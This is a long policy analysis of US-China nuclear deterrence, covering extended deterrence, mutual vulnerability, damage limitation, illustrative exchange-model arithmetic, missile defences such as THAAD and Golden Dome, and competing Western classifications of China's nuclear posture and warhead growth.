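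Extended deterrence is less credible than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country, because an American president would have to risk Los Angeles to protect Tokyo or Seoul. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary during the Cold War, reckoned that a five per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took a 95 per cent chance to reassure the Europeans. Similarly, Beijing may be cautious if it thinks Washington might fight, but Japan wants to be nearly certain that it would. CSIS cites Healey in noting that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy made no explicit commitment to extended deterrence.

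If allies lose confidence, they might give in to Chinese pressure or build their own nuclear weapons. In *Trump's nuclear review*, Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026) wanted the Pentagon to keep limiting nuclear proliferation as it revised its strategy.

Washington has declined to make a no-first-use pledge largely because of its allies. Liang (2026) notes in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that the Trump and Biden administrations both kept the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack on the United States, its allies or its partners. The Biden administration considered such a pledge for its 2022 review but rejected it as too risky because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could cause strategic-scale damage. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed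 in August 2026 that the policy would not change.

China's conventional buildup has probably made it harder for Washington to reconsider. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first because it doubted it could stop the Soviet army without them. Colby predicted in 2014, before he took up his present post, that Washington might similarly rely on nuclear weapons to make up for conventional inferiority. The United States might need the threat of first use most in a war over Taiwan, with which it has no defence treaty.

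One Chinese answer builds on Li Bin's observation that nuclear-armed states have accepted conventional setbacks rather than use nuclear weapons. If Washington would probably do the same, it would give up little by promising not to use them first. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons against countries that do not have them, so by its reasoning Japan and South Korea need no nuclear protection against China. But that promise does nothing to deter the conventional missile attack that these allies fear most. Li's point is stronger, though an ally might still value a small chance of American nuclear use if it made Beijing hesitate.

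### Whether to acknowledge mutual vulnerability

For similar reasons, successive administrations have refused to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. Matthew Costlow, an American nuclear analyst whom Perkovich quotes, thinks Beijing would take such an acknowledgement to mean that Washington was ready to sacrifice any interest that conflicted with China's. He expects it would encourage Chinese territorial claims and frighten American allies. Masashi Murano, a Japanese defence analyst, also fears that China would feel freer to use its conventional forces, and thinks the United States might have to make significant concessions in its force posture.

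If each country is sure that the other will not start a nuclear war, it may feel safer starting a smaller one. Strategists call this danger the stability-instability paradox. China could blockade an island or ram ships in disputed waters, expecting that Washington would not risk nuclear retaliation to stop it. According to Yao, American participants in the unofficial talks also said that a president who accepted mutual vulnerability could expect his opponents to accuse him of weakness.

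Perkovich replies that mutual vulnerability is already a fact. Costlow counters that "reality is what the state makes of it", so the United States could still choose to compete for a better position. But according to Perkovich, either country has the money and industry to build enough weapons to overwhelm the other's defences, even if China has not yet done so. He quotes Roberts, who expects the United States to be in a relationship of mutual vulnerability with China "whether or not it accepts it in a political sense".

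If Perkovich is right, denying American vulnerability encourages both countries to seek more weapons. Chinese analysts read American statements in favour of nuclear superiority as evidence that Washington wants to disarm China, which gives Beijing more reason to build. Americans then see a larger Chinese force and call for more weapons. Perkovich also hopes that leaders who stopped trying to escape retaliation would spend more on non-nuclear defence. He would give priority to supplies, better-protected air bases, anti-submarine warfare and communications that can survive an attack, and he considers a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy redundant.

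He doubts that a statement would embolden Beijing. Chinese officials already believe that the United States seeks military superiority and regime change, and one declaration is unlikely to change their view. Murano himself expects China to become more assertive whatever Washington says. But if Chinese leaders would give a declaration so little weight, it would not reassure them much either, which weakens the case for making one. Its value would then depend mainly on whether it changed what the United States built, and on whether other countries blamed China for refusing talks afterwards. The fear about allies is harder to dismiss, because they might lose confidence even if Beijing ignored the statement.

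Some Americans would acknowledge vulnerability only in return for something, such as Chinese steps towards arms control. The Chinese reply is that China should not have to give anything in return for an admission of fact. Perkovich thinks China has the stronger bargaining position and that a negotiated exchange would take a very long time. He would have the United States acknowledge vulnerability first and then see whether China agreed to serious talks.

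### Limiting the damage from a Chinese strike

Washington could accept that China would always be able to hit the United States and still try to reduce the number of warheads that arrived. This is called damage limitation, and it means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, intercepting them in flight or disabling them by other means, such as a cyber attack. If China could deliver 200 warheads and the United States could cut that to 20, the result would still be a catastrophe, but millions more Americans might survive.

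Advocates believe damage limitation also helps before a war. Suppose China fires one nuclear weapon at an American base and Washington is considering a small strike in reply. If both governments know that China would suffer more at every further step, China has more reason to stop. The American scholar Matthew Kroenig has argued that nuclear superiority gives a country an advantage in crises by letting it run greater risks. The Arms Control Association regards this approach as untested.

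Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter made the best-known case against damage limitation in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), where MAD stands for mutual assured destruction. They argued that China could probably defeat the effort by improving its forces. They also argued that the capability would do little to help America deter attacks on its allies, but would increase pressure to escalate in a crisis and make American intentions look more hostile. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green are more optimistic about finding hidden weapons. They have argued from the Cold War record that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles better than most outsiders realised.

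Even if such tracking works, damage limitation would add to the pressure on China to launch early in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The mission also requires more warheads as China builds more silos. If the United States needs two warheads to destroy a silo, every 100 new silos would require 200, more than a tenth of its deployed warheads.

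The second Trump administration may now be reducing its commitment to damage limitation. In August 2026 NBC News reported that Colby and Correll were leading a review that would give it less emphasis and concentrate on short-range tactical weapons for regional wars. That month Colby said of the United States and China, "Nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate," which Liang thinks came close to recognising mutual vulnerability. Colby was concerned that American leaders would lack believable options in a war over limited stakes. NDTV's *New Nuclear Plan As US Updates War Strategy Against China Or Russia* reports that a senior defence official gave NBC the same reason, saying that extended deterrence is credible only if leaders have nuclear weapons they could plausibly use.

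It is unclear how far the change will go. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Colby calling the work a "relook at the employment guidance", the instructions on how American forces would use nuclear weapons. He later called the review relatively limited and denied seeking more emphasis on short-range weapons, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. Some in Congress want a larger strategic force, and Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reported that on 24 November two Democratic senators were still asking for a classified briefing on the review.

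If Washington gave up damage limitation, it would meet one of the main conditions of Li Bin's "asymmetric strategic stability", but Beijing would still have reason to worry. The Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 fiscal year, although Congress may not provide it all. In 2022 Colby and a co-author also recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. A Chinese planner could conclude that the United States had become less interested in destroying China's nuclear force and more willing to use nuclear weapons first over Taiwan.

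## Whether China could be sure of retaliating

Chinese specialists say the United States threatens China's ability to retaliate, while Perkovich thinks the United States is already vulnerable to China. Much of this disagreement is about how many Chinese warheads would survive an American first strike and reach their targets. Neither government publishes its estimate, so outside analysts have made their own.

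In an exchange model, the analyst lists one side's nuclear weapons, assigns the other side's warheads to them and calculates each weapon's chance of surviving. For a missile in a silo, that chance depends on the accuracy of the attacking warhead and the strength of the silo. For a missile on a truck, it depends mostly on whether the attacker can find it.

### What would survive a first strike

Wu Riqiang, who has taught at Renmin University in Beijing, used a simplified exchange model in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) to test whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation was far from assured in all three cases and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he called China's reliance on an attacker's doubts "first strike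 uncertainty" and added that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter.

Wu explained China's tolerance of this risk in a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In his view, China counts on a general taboo against using nuclear weapons and puts political control of its own weapons ahead of their survival. Storing warheads away from missiles fits those priorities. But having a weak force doesn't prove that Chinese leaders thought it was enough. They may have wanted a better one and been unable to build it, especially in 1984.

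Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, were more confident in China's force. In *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (2015), they modelled an American first strike in 1996, 2003 and 2010, and projected one for 2017. As late as 2003, only a handful of Chinese systems might have survived, and that depended largely on China getting its only missile submarine, which was unreliable, to sea beforehand. More warheads survived in the 2010 and 2017 cases, after China introduced road-mobile intercontinental missiles and newer submarines. RAND concluded that by then no foreign leader could contemplate a disarming strike "with any degree of confidence", although the United States would still have at least thirteen times as many warheads as China in 2017.

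RAND and Wu disagree about 2010 less than these conclusions suggest, because RAND's strongest statement is about an American president's confidence in a first strike, while Wu's is about a Chinese leader's confidence in retaliation. If an American attack had a 60 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese missile, a president would be reckless to order it, but a Chinese leader could hardly call retaliation assured. RAND itself gave China only "low confidence" in its second strike in 2010, rising to "medium" in 2017.

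In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a Princeton dissertation, Milne (2017) also ran exchange calculations and found that the two countries were mutually vulnerable, but that the United States might still reduce its risk under certain conditions. The American and Chinese experts and former officials she interviewed appeared to accept that mutual vulnerability existed but were much less certain that it would last. Her history of the Cold War suggests that this doubt matters, because the United States and the Soviet Union had the technical basis for a durable balance by the mid-1960s but both kept trying to escape it.

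China's larger arsenal has not settled whether it could be sure of retaliating. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applied a model based on Wu's to China's forces in 2025 and to a notional force for 2035. It found that China should not currently expect any of its silos to survive an attack by accurate American warheads. Even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, probably only two or three would survive. China's submarines are much noisier than American and Russian ones, and in a crisis American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

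Most of the retaliation would therefore have to come from missiles on trucks. CSIS calculated that in the 2030s an American attack could leave China with at most 22 mobile launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China had dispersed its launchers and put them on high alert. If the missiles were still in their peacetime garrisons, far fewer would survive. The estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that Beijing is cautious in estimating how many of its warheads would work.

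The more warning these launchers have, the larger the area an attacker must cover. With half an hour's warning, a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point. With fifteen minutes' warning, the radius is 10 kilometres and the area is a quarter as large. In an article summarised in English by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), an American advocacy group, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi argued that American submarines close to China could reduce the value of its mobile missiles because the submarines' missiles would arrive sooner.

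CSIS nevertheless thought it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit its advantage. If Washington held half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, it would have about 885 for China, and attacking 350 new silos with two warheads each would use 700 of them. The silos would therefore make the United States use most of its available warheads, even though few of the missiles in them would survive. China could also fire the missiles before American warheads arrived, but it has only three early-warning satellites and would need a better warning system to do this reliably. Wu thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical ability.

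### How survival and missile defence combine

An invented example shows why a modest defence can matter so much to a small force. Every value in it is an assumption. Suppose China has N warheads, each with a probability s of surviving the American attack and being launched, and a probability q of then getting past the defence. Any one warhead arrives with probability sq and fails to arrive with probability 1 − sq. All N fail with probability (1 − sq)^N, so the chance that at least one arrives is

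1 − (1 − sq)^N.

Suppose China has 20 warheads, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike. If there is no missile defence, every surviving warhead gets through (q = 1), and the chance that at least one reaches the United States is about 88 per cent. Few US presidents would accept that risk for any gain in Asia.

Now suppose that the United States fires four interceptors at each surviving warhead and that each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. A warhead gets through only if all four miss, so q is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The chance that at least one warhead arrives falls to about 12 per cent. On average two warheads survive the attack, so the United States would usually need just eight interceptors.

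The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. It built them to defend against North Korea, but their purpose doesn't change the calculation of whether China could retaliate.

If China has 300 warheads with the same 10 per cent chance of survival, about 30 survive. The 44 interceptors, fired four to a warhead, can engage only 11 of them. The other 19 face no defence, and one of the 11 may get through, so about 20 warheads arrive. Once the interceptors have run out, roughly one more warhead reaches an American city for every ten China adds to its force.

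This helps explain why China might answer a small defence with a much larger force. According to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025), China's intercontinental missiles increased from about two dozen at the end of the Cold War to about eight dozen in 2021, probably because of concern about American missile defences. This explanation fits the period before the new silo fields better than the buildup since. Fixed silos that commercial satellites can photograph would be an odd choice if survivability were China's only aim.

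China could also improve the other terms in the formula. Li and Nie thought it had relatively cheap ways to protect its ability to retaliate. If each of the two surviving warheads in the small force released nine convincing decoys, the United States would face 20 objects and could cover only 11, so about one of the two warheads would probably meet no interceptor. A higher survival rate would help even more. To have 100 weapons left after an attack, the number Li considered sufficient, China would need 1,000 warheads if 10 per cent survived but only 200 if half did. This is why, according to testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2012), which advises Congress, "lean and effective" implies no fixed number.

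The formula assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but a real attack might disable many at once. Suppose a US attack had a 90 per cent chance of disabling China's command system and preventing any launch, but otherwise left all 20 warheads usable. An average of two would still be available, but the chance that any arrived, even without a missile defence, would fall from 88 per cent to 10 per cent. A force of 300 with the same weakness would also have only a 10 per cent chance. More warheads would make retaliation more likely only if they didn't all depend on the same radio links, roads or storage sites.

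Shared faults could also weaken the defence. If a common flaw made all the interceptors fail together half the time, and they never missed otherwise, the small Chinese force would have about a 44 per cent chance of landing a warhead, instead of 12 per cent. Neither government could know beforehand how closely the failures on either side would be linked. A cautious Chinese planner would probably assume that his own weapons might fail together and that the American interceptors would not.

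### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Even without using a nuclear weapon, the United States might reduce China's chance of retaliating. Zhao (2011) described growing American interest in conventional weapons that could hit fleeting or deeply buried targets and the nuclear forces of potential adversaries. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese nuclear modernization*, China's modernisation is meant to let part of its nuclear force survive a nuclear or conventional attack. A conventional attack would create the dilemma over no first use that Chinese strategists raised in the unofficial talks.

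Two operations in 2025 gave Chinese planners new reason to worry. Israel says it destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. According to CSIS, Israel combined precision strikes with years of intelligence work and drones it had smuggled into Iran. Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks and used them to attack Russian bombers at their bases, hitting about 40 aircraft by CSIS's count.

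The Iranian case is less alarming for China than it looks, because two thirds of the launchers survived even by Israel's account. Israel's strikes were a great success against conventional missiles, but a similar survival rate among nuclear missiles would be a catastrophe for the attacker. Israel also controlled the air over its targets, which the United States could not count on doing over China. CSIS adds that American cruise missiles lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China and that a war might already have used up many of them. Cruise missiles could still help against mobile missile garrisons, and a Chinese planner has to consider them together with American nuclear weapons and interceptors.

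Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American advances of this kind could put strong pressure on China to expand its force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, observed that Chinese scholars concentrate on making the force more survivable, which they consider good for stability, while most Western scholars worry that Chinese modernisation will make escalation more likely in a crisis. Both could be right. For instance, dispersing mobile missiles early would protect them, but Washington might think China was preparing to fire.

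### The radar in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a system that intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight. They said it was meant to defend against North Korea. THAAD's interceptors cannot stop a Chinese missile on its way to the United States, and Beijing objected mainly to the radar.

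A long-range defence works better if it detects an attack early. A radar near China might track a missile soon after launch and help interceptors thousands of kilometres away to distinguish the warhead from its decoys. In the invented example, this would lower q. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders claimed that THAAD's radar could look deep into China while its interceptors would give South Korea no real protection. *THAAD Deployment in South Korea*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, explains that many Chinese strategists thought distances in Korea were too short for THAAD to be useful there, so they inferred that the United States had another purpose.

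In February 2016 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked the United States and South Korea for a "convincing explanation", according to ICAS's *THAAD* (2016). In March the American deputy secretary of state, Antony Blinken, proposed a technical briefing. Ynetnews quoted him as saying that China might not believe American assurances, so the United States would go through the technology and specifications and explain "what the technology does and what it doesn't do".

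China declined. A foreign ministry spokesman, Hong Lei, said that the deployment was "not a simple technical issue" but a strategic one (The Korea Times, 2016). This was partly reasonable, because American engineers could have explained the radar's range at the time but could not promise that a later administration would not use its data to defend the United States. Still, the radar's range and field of view were matters of fact, and a briefing might have narrowed the argument. It would also have been useful to know how much the radar would add to the two of the same type that the United States already had in Japan. Beijing's refusal made it easier for Americans to conclude that its real complaint was about the alliance.

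Before the THAAD deployment, both China and South Korea had shown restraint, according to a 2016 Carnegie Endowment commentary. Seoul had resisted American suggestions that it accept THAAD, partly because it was concerned about China's reaction. China usually fired its test missiles from east to west because tests in the other direction might have looked threatening to South Korea. The deployment upset this informal arrangement, which had not required either country to disclose its technology.

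### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for what became Golden Dome, a missile defence system for the whole United States that would include interceptors in space. In May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be working by the end of his term. The Pentagon's request for 2027 is a tenth of that. The programme's final size and the number of missiles it could stop are still uncertain.

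Space-based interceptors would be designed to destroy a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. If they worked, a Chinese missile with several warheads would be as easy to stop as a missile with one. But interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a few would be within reach of a launch site at any moment. The United States would therefore need a great many of them to stop a large salvo.

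CSIS notes that 30 surviving Chinese warheads would fall within the "limited" attack that advocates of better homeland defences want to intercept. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, engaging all 30 would take 120 interceptors, nearly three times as many as the United States has now. The chance that at least one warhead arrived would still be about 86 per cent, almost the same as for the force of 20 warheads facing no defence. Such a defence would save many cities but would not give a president much confidence that all were safe. China has to order its missiles before it knows whether American interceptors will be this good or much better.

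CSIS suggests that the United States could protect its missile silos with short-range interceptors that cover only a small area. These would help American weapons survive a first strike but would not stop Chinese retaliation against cities, so they should worry Beijing less than wider defences would.

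## How Western analysts classify China's nuclear posture

Estimates of how many Chinese warheads would survive an attack don't show what Chinese leaders intend to do with them, so Western analysts have tried to work this out by classifying China's nuclear posture, meaning the weapons a country builds, how ready it keeps them and what it plans to hit. They disagree over whether to call it minimum deterrence, limited deterrence or assured retaliation. The choice affects how large they expect the arsenal to become and whether they think China might use nuclear weapons to fight a war as well as to answer a nuclear attack.

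### Minimum deterrence

A country that practises minimum deterrence keeps a small nuclear force capable of some retaliation, and assumes this is enough to prevent an attack. Jeffrey Lewis, in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), argued that Chinese leaders had thought this way from the start. He took his title from Marshal Nie Rongzhen, one of the founders of China's nuclear programme, who had wanted the means to hit back if "the imperialists" attacked China with nuclear weapons.

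If Lewis was right, China would have little use for a large arsenal or for battlefield weapons. It could keep its missiles off alert and its warheads in storage, and it would aim mainly at cities. The force he described in his doctoral dissertation of the same title fit this account, with about 80 operational warheads, all for land-based missiles, and no tactical weapons. China had kept to this pattern even as the threats it faced changed greatly, which suggested to Lewis that the restraint was deliberate.

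In *Nuclear Minimalism*, a review of Lewis's book for the Arms Control Association, Roberts accepted Lewis's history but thought the evidence too mixed for confident predictions. China's missile force had been receiving money and political support for a decade, and Chinese experts were talking about putting five to seven warheads on each existing silo-based missile. Roberts thought such steps could raise the number of Chinese warheads able to reach the United States from 20 to 100 or more. Lewis had written that Chinese advocates of a much larger force were unlikely to have much influence over the next decade. He was right about that decade, since the Pentagon still estimated the whole stockpile to be in the low 200s in 2020.

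Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, objected that Lewis had inferred what Chinese leaders believed from the size of their force, when a government may have a small force for other reasons. For two decades after its first test, China's military had neither the expertise nor the political freedom to work out a nuclear strategy. Still, Fravel and Medeiros agreed with Lewis that poverty was not the main explanation for the small force. China had finished developing two regional missiles by the 1970s and could have mass-produced them, but it added them only slowly.

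### Limited deterrence

In *China's New "Old Thinking"* (1995), Alastair Iain Johnston found a more ambitious idea among Chinese military strategists, called limited deterrence. It requires enough varied forces to fight and control a limited nuclear war. China could then respond to a small strike with a small one, as in the American argument for low-yield weapons. The strategists hoped that an enemy who expected a damaging response at every level of fighting would never attack.

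This requires a much larger and more complicated force. Johnston listed more tactical, regional and intercontinental weapons, accurate enough to hit an enemy's forces. They would have to be mobile, usable in the earliest stages of a nuclear crisis and able to get through missile defences. China would also need early-warning satellites and some missile defence of its own. It had no such capabilities in 1995, so Johnston expected a visible effort to acquire them over the next decade or so, unless budgets or arms control constrained it.

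Hua (1998), a Chinese specialist at a research institute of China's state aerospace corporation, thought Johnston had exaggerated the influence of this school. In *China's Strategic Missile Programs*, Hua wrote that the writers Johnston cited did not represent the PLA. Hua pointed to a 1993 guideline from General Liu Huaqing, then China's highest-ranking officer, that put economic growth first and told the armed forces to live within their means. Hua also cited Cao Lugong, a military strategist who warned that competing with the United States would lead China into the trap that had destroyed the Soviet Union. Hua preferred to call Chinese policy "limited development", arguing in part that China could not afford more. That argument weakened as China grew richer.

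China's military funding grew in the 1990s, but the PLA spent the money mainly on conventional forces for a war over Taiwan. Fravel and Medeiros concluded that China had discussed limited deterrence and rejected it. Johnston's forecast therefore did not come true when he expected. His list is still useful because several items on it have appeared since.

### Assured retaliation

Fravel and Medeiros argued that China relies on a force able to survive a first strike and hit back, without options for fighting a nuclear war. They read PLA textbooks, leaders' memoirs and Communist Party documents. The textbooks described only one kind of operation for China's nuclear missiles, a counterstrike, which would begin "only after the enemy implements a nuclear strike against us". Missile units planned and trained on the assumption that they had already been hit.

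The target lists were broader than minimum deterrence would suggest. One textbook listed military forces, transport networks and urban industry, and the counterstrike was meant to shock the enemy into ending the war. China would need missiles that were easier to hide and quicker to fire, and it could keep them at low readiness until a crisis.

Minimum deterrence implies that a modest number of weapons is enough, while assured retaliation, like China's phrase "lean and effective", sets no number. Fravel and Medeiros nevertheless saw little evidence in 2010 that China planned to have more than 500 warheads. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel expected only modest growth, according to the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, a summary of their article. The Pentagon estimates that China passed 500 warheads in 2023.

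A theory that fits either 200 warheads or 1,000 cannot be tested by counting warheads, though defenders of the label can reply, perhaps correctly, that the threat from American forces grew faster than anyone expected. Fravel and Medeiros offered a better test by naming two developments that might show a change of posture: missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which are useful for a first strike, and a nuclear role for China's new regional and air-launched missiles beyond replacing old ones.

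Kristensen and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of China's DF-5 missiles can carry multiple warheads, and the newer DF-41 can probably carry up to three. Extra warheads are an obvious answer to missile defence. The DF-26, with about 100 nuclear warheads, has apparently replaced an older regional missile, so part of its nuclear role is not new. The clearest change is in China's bomber force, which had no active nuclear mission until about 2017. In September 2025 China paraded an air-launched nuclear ballistic missile, though Kristensen's team assigns the bombers only about 20 warheads.

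### Warheads, silos and projections

The Pentagon raised its estimate of China's stockpile from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 400 in 2022 and more than 600 in 2024. In December 2025 it reported that the stockpile had "remained in the low 600s through 2024" because production had slowed (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). It still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

These totals are intelligence estimates, and the Pentagon rarely publishes the evidence behind them. The FAS team's estimate rose from about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, published in March 2025, to 620 in July 2026, or about 15 warheads a year. China would have to add about 85 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, so the Pentagon's projection requires production to speed up again.

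Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023. The same method produced its 2022 projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which later reports have left out. American agencies greatly overestimated China's growth before 2020. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported that year. Most academics then underestimated growth after 2020, so there is reason to be cautious about any figure for 2035.

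The supply of plutonium offers a partial check. China had about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons in 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Kristensen and colleagues think that China's stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads, but that 1,000 more by 2035 would require new production. China is building two reactors at Xiapu that could provide the plutonium. It says they are for civilian power, and some experts consider this type of reactor a very inefficient source of weapons material. The first began running at low power in 2023, but as of early 2026, outsiders could not tell whether it was supplying electricity.

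The missile silos are much easier to observe. China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts in March 2020, and outside researchers, including Lewis, found them in commercial satellite images the following year. There are 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, mostly about three kilometres apart. China is also adding 30 silos for the older DF-5 in mountains farther east. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American land-based force.

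The contents of the silos are less certain. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31 missiles. The FAS team searched images from several commercial companies and found no sign of widespread loading, although the team could have missed it. The Pentagon also counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles. A missile in a silo may also have no warhead, since China may keep the warheads nearby and install them only in a crisis. That would fit the underground sites at Hami and the tunnels that workers were still digging at Yumen in March 2026.

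If China eventually put one single-warhead missile in every new desert silo, its intercontinental missiles would carry about 600 warheads, up from just over 400 today. The total could be higher if each missile can carry more than one. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a stronger nuclear force, cites a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born physicist at Harvard, to argue that FAS and others have greatly underestimated Chinese warhead design. Smaller warheads would make it easier to put several on a DF-31, but the FAS team still counts one warhead per DF-31 because it has no firm evidence of more.

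Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated. They have not denied building the silos, and have barely acknowledged them.

### Firing before an attack arrives

Silos are hard to protect against accurate warheads, but their missiles can be fired quickly. Many American analysts therefore connect the silo fields with launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike". The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

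Erickson (2025), summarising that report, writes that China can detect an intercontinental missile in 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes. An American missile takes about half an hour to reach China, so an alert after four minutes would leave about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, reach Xi Jinping, obtain his decision and fire. If the missile came from a submarine near China and took 15 minutes, about 11 would remain. The Pentagon believes China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, while CSIS counts three. The number could affect how far Chinese leaders would trust an alarm.

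Training also provides some evidence. In a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from their current position. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves that China has formally changed its policy. China may want to be able to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without keeping missiles ready to launch in peacetime the way Russia and the United States do. Chinese officials describe a "moderate" level of alert that rises on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Xi has also removed many senior officers of the missile force for corruption since 2023. Reports of faulty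 silo lids are unlikely to have encouraged him to give his commanders armed missiles.

Regular launch on warning would be hard to reconcile with Lewis's account of minimum deterrence, because he thought Chinese leaders feared losing control of alert forces more than they feared a surprise attack. It would also change the posture that Fravel and Medeiros described, in which China absorbs a nuclear strike before retaliating. They did find Chinese sources suggesting that reliable warning of an attack might be enough for China to retaliate, so the idea was not new. The best evidence of a change would be warheads on many silo-based missiles in peacetime, because a missile without its warhead cannot be ready in 26 minutes.

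### Smaller weapons

The best support for limited deterrence comes from American reports about lower-yield weapons. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that China is "probably pursuing" warheads below 10 kilotons, less powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. It named the DF-26 and the new bomber missile as accurate regional weapons that could carry them. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the Pentagon as linking such weapons to the PLA's long-held wish for "limited nuclear counterstrikes against military targets" and for control over nuclear escalation. The newspaper also wrote that the PLA was building these warheads, a stronger claim than the Pentagon's "probably pursuing".

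China may not need a new warhead design. Kristensen and colleagues point out that it could disable an existing warhead's second stage, which produces most of the explosion, as the United States did for one of its submarine missiles. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, so the absence of visible evidence proves little.

In another summary of the Pentagon report, Erickson writes that China is acquiring "more flexible options at manifold rungs of the escalation ladder". This is close to what Johnston expected. China now has early-warning satellites, mobile and accurate regional missiles, and intercontinental missiles built with missile defences in mind. But having the equipment for limited nuclear war does not show that China plans to fight one. The Pentagon uses the word "counterstrikes", so China might intend to use even these weapons only after an enemy had used nuclear weapons.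 About 100 of China's 620 warheads are for regional missiles, which is enough for some limited strikes but hardly enough to fight at every level.

Chinese views on escalation also counted against limited deterrence until recently. In 2019 Cunningham and Fravel used Chinese writings and interviews to show that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, but were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. People who believe both things have little reason to buy weapons for limited nuclear war. Cunningham and Fravel thought this confidence was dangerous because Chinese leaders might overlook how a step such as dispersing missiles would look to Washington. If the Pentagon is right about what the PLA wants, either Chinese thinking has changed since 2019 or Cunningham and Fravel's sources did not include the officers who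 want limited options.

Assured retaliation still describes China's stated doctrine and most of its force better than the other labels do. Minimum deterrence fits much less well than it did in 2007. The evidence for limited deterrence is stronger than it was in 2010, but most of it concerns weapons, and the evidence about plans comes largely from the Pentagon.

### Retaliation, Taiwan or status

Even analysts who agree on a label disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear forces so much and so quickly. Some think Beijing mainly wants to be surer it can retaliate as American missile defences and conventional weapons improve. The new silo fields only partly fit this explanation, because CSIS expects few of their missiles to survive a nuclear attack. The silos would help mainly by absorbing American warheads or by letting China launch on warning.

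Other analysts think China wants nuclear cover for a conventional war over Taiwan, which would deliberately exploit the stability-instability paradox. The Biden administration warned in its 2022 review that China might use its new options for coercion, including "military provocations against U.S. Allies and partners in the region". The Pentagon went further in 2024, writing that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. First use would contradict China's no-first-use pledge. The Pentagon's assessment is a judgement about what leaders would do in desperation, so it cannot be confirmed by counting silos.

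These explanations are hard to separate because a force that can reliably retaliate also makes it safer for China to take risks. Chinese leaders could build it out of fear and become bolder once they had it. Kristensen and colleagues add that it might instead make them less likely to overreact to a threat against their weapons.

A third explanation is political status. The Pentagon's 2024 report attributed the buildup to Beijing's view of a long-term competition with the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*. Tong Zhao also emphasises the leadership's political beliefs over any precise military requirement. On this view, China wants an arsenal that looks fitting for a great power, whether or not each weapon has a military purpose. American commanders have said that China seeks to match or surpass the United States, but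 even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. China is much closer in intercontinental missiles, and could match the American or Russian number by 2030, Breaking Defense reported in June 2025. But a country building for prestige would normally want people to notice, and Beijing has said almost nothing about its silos.

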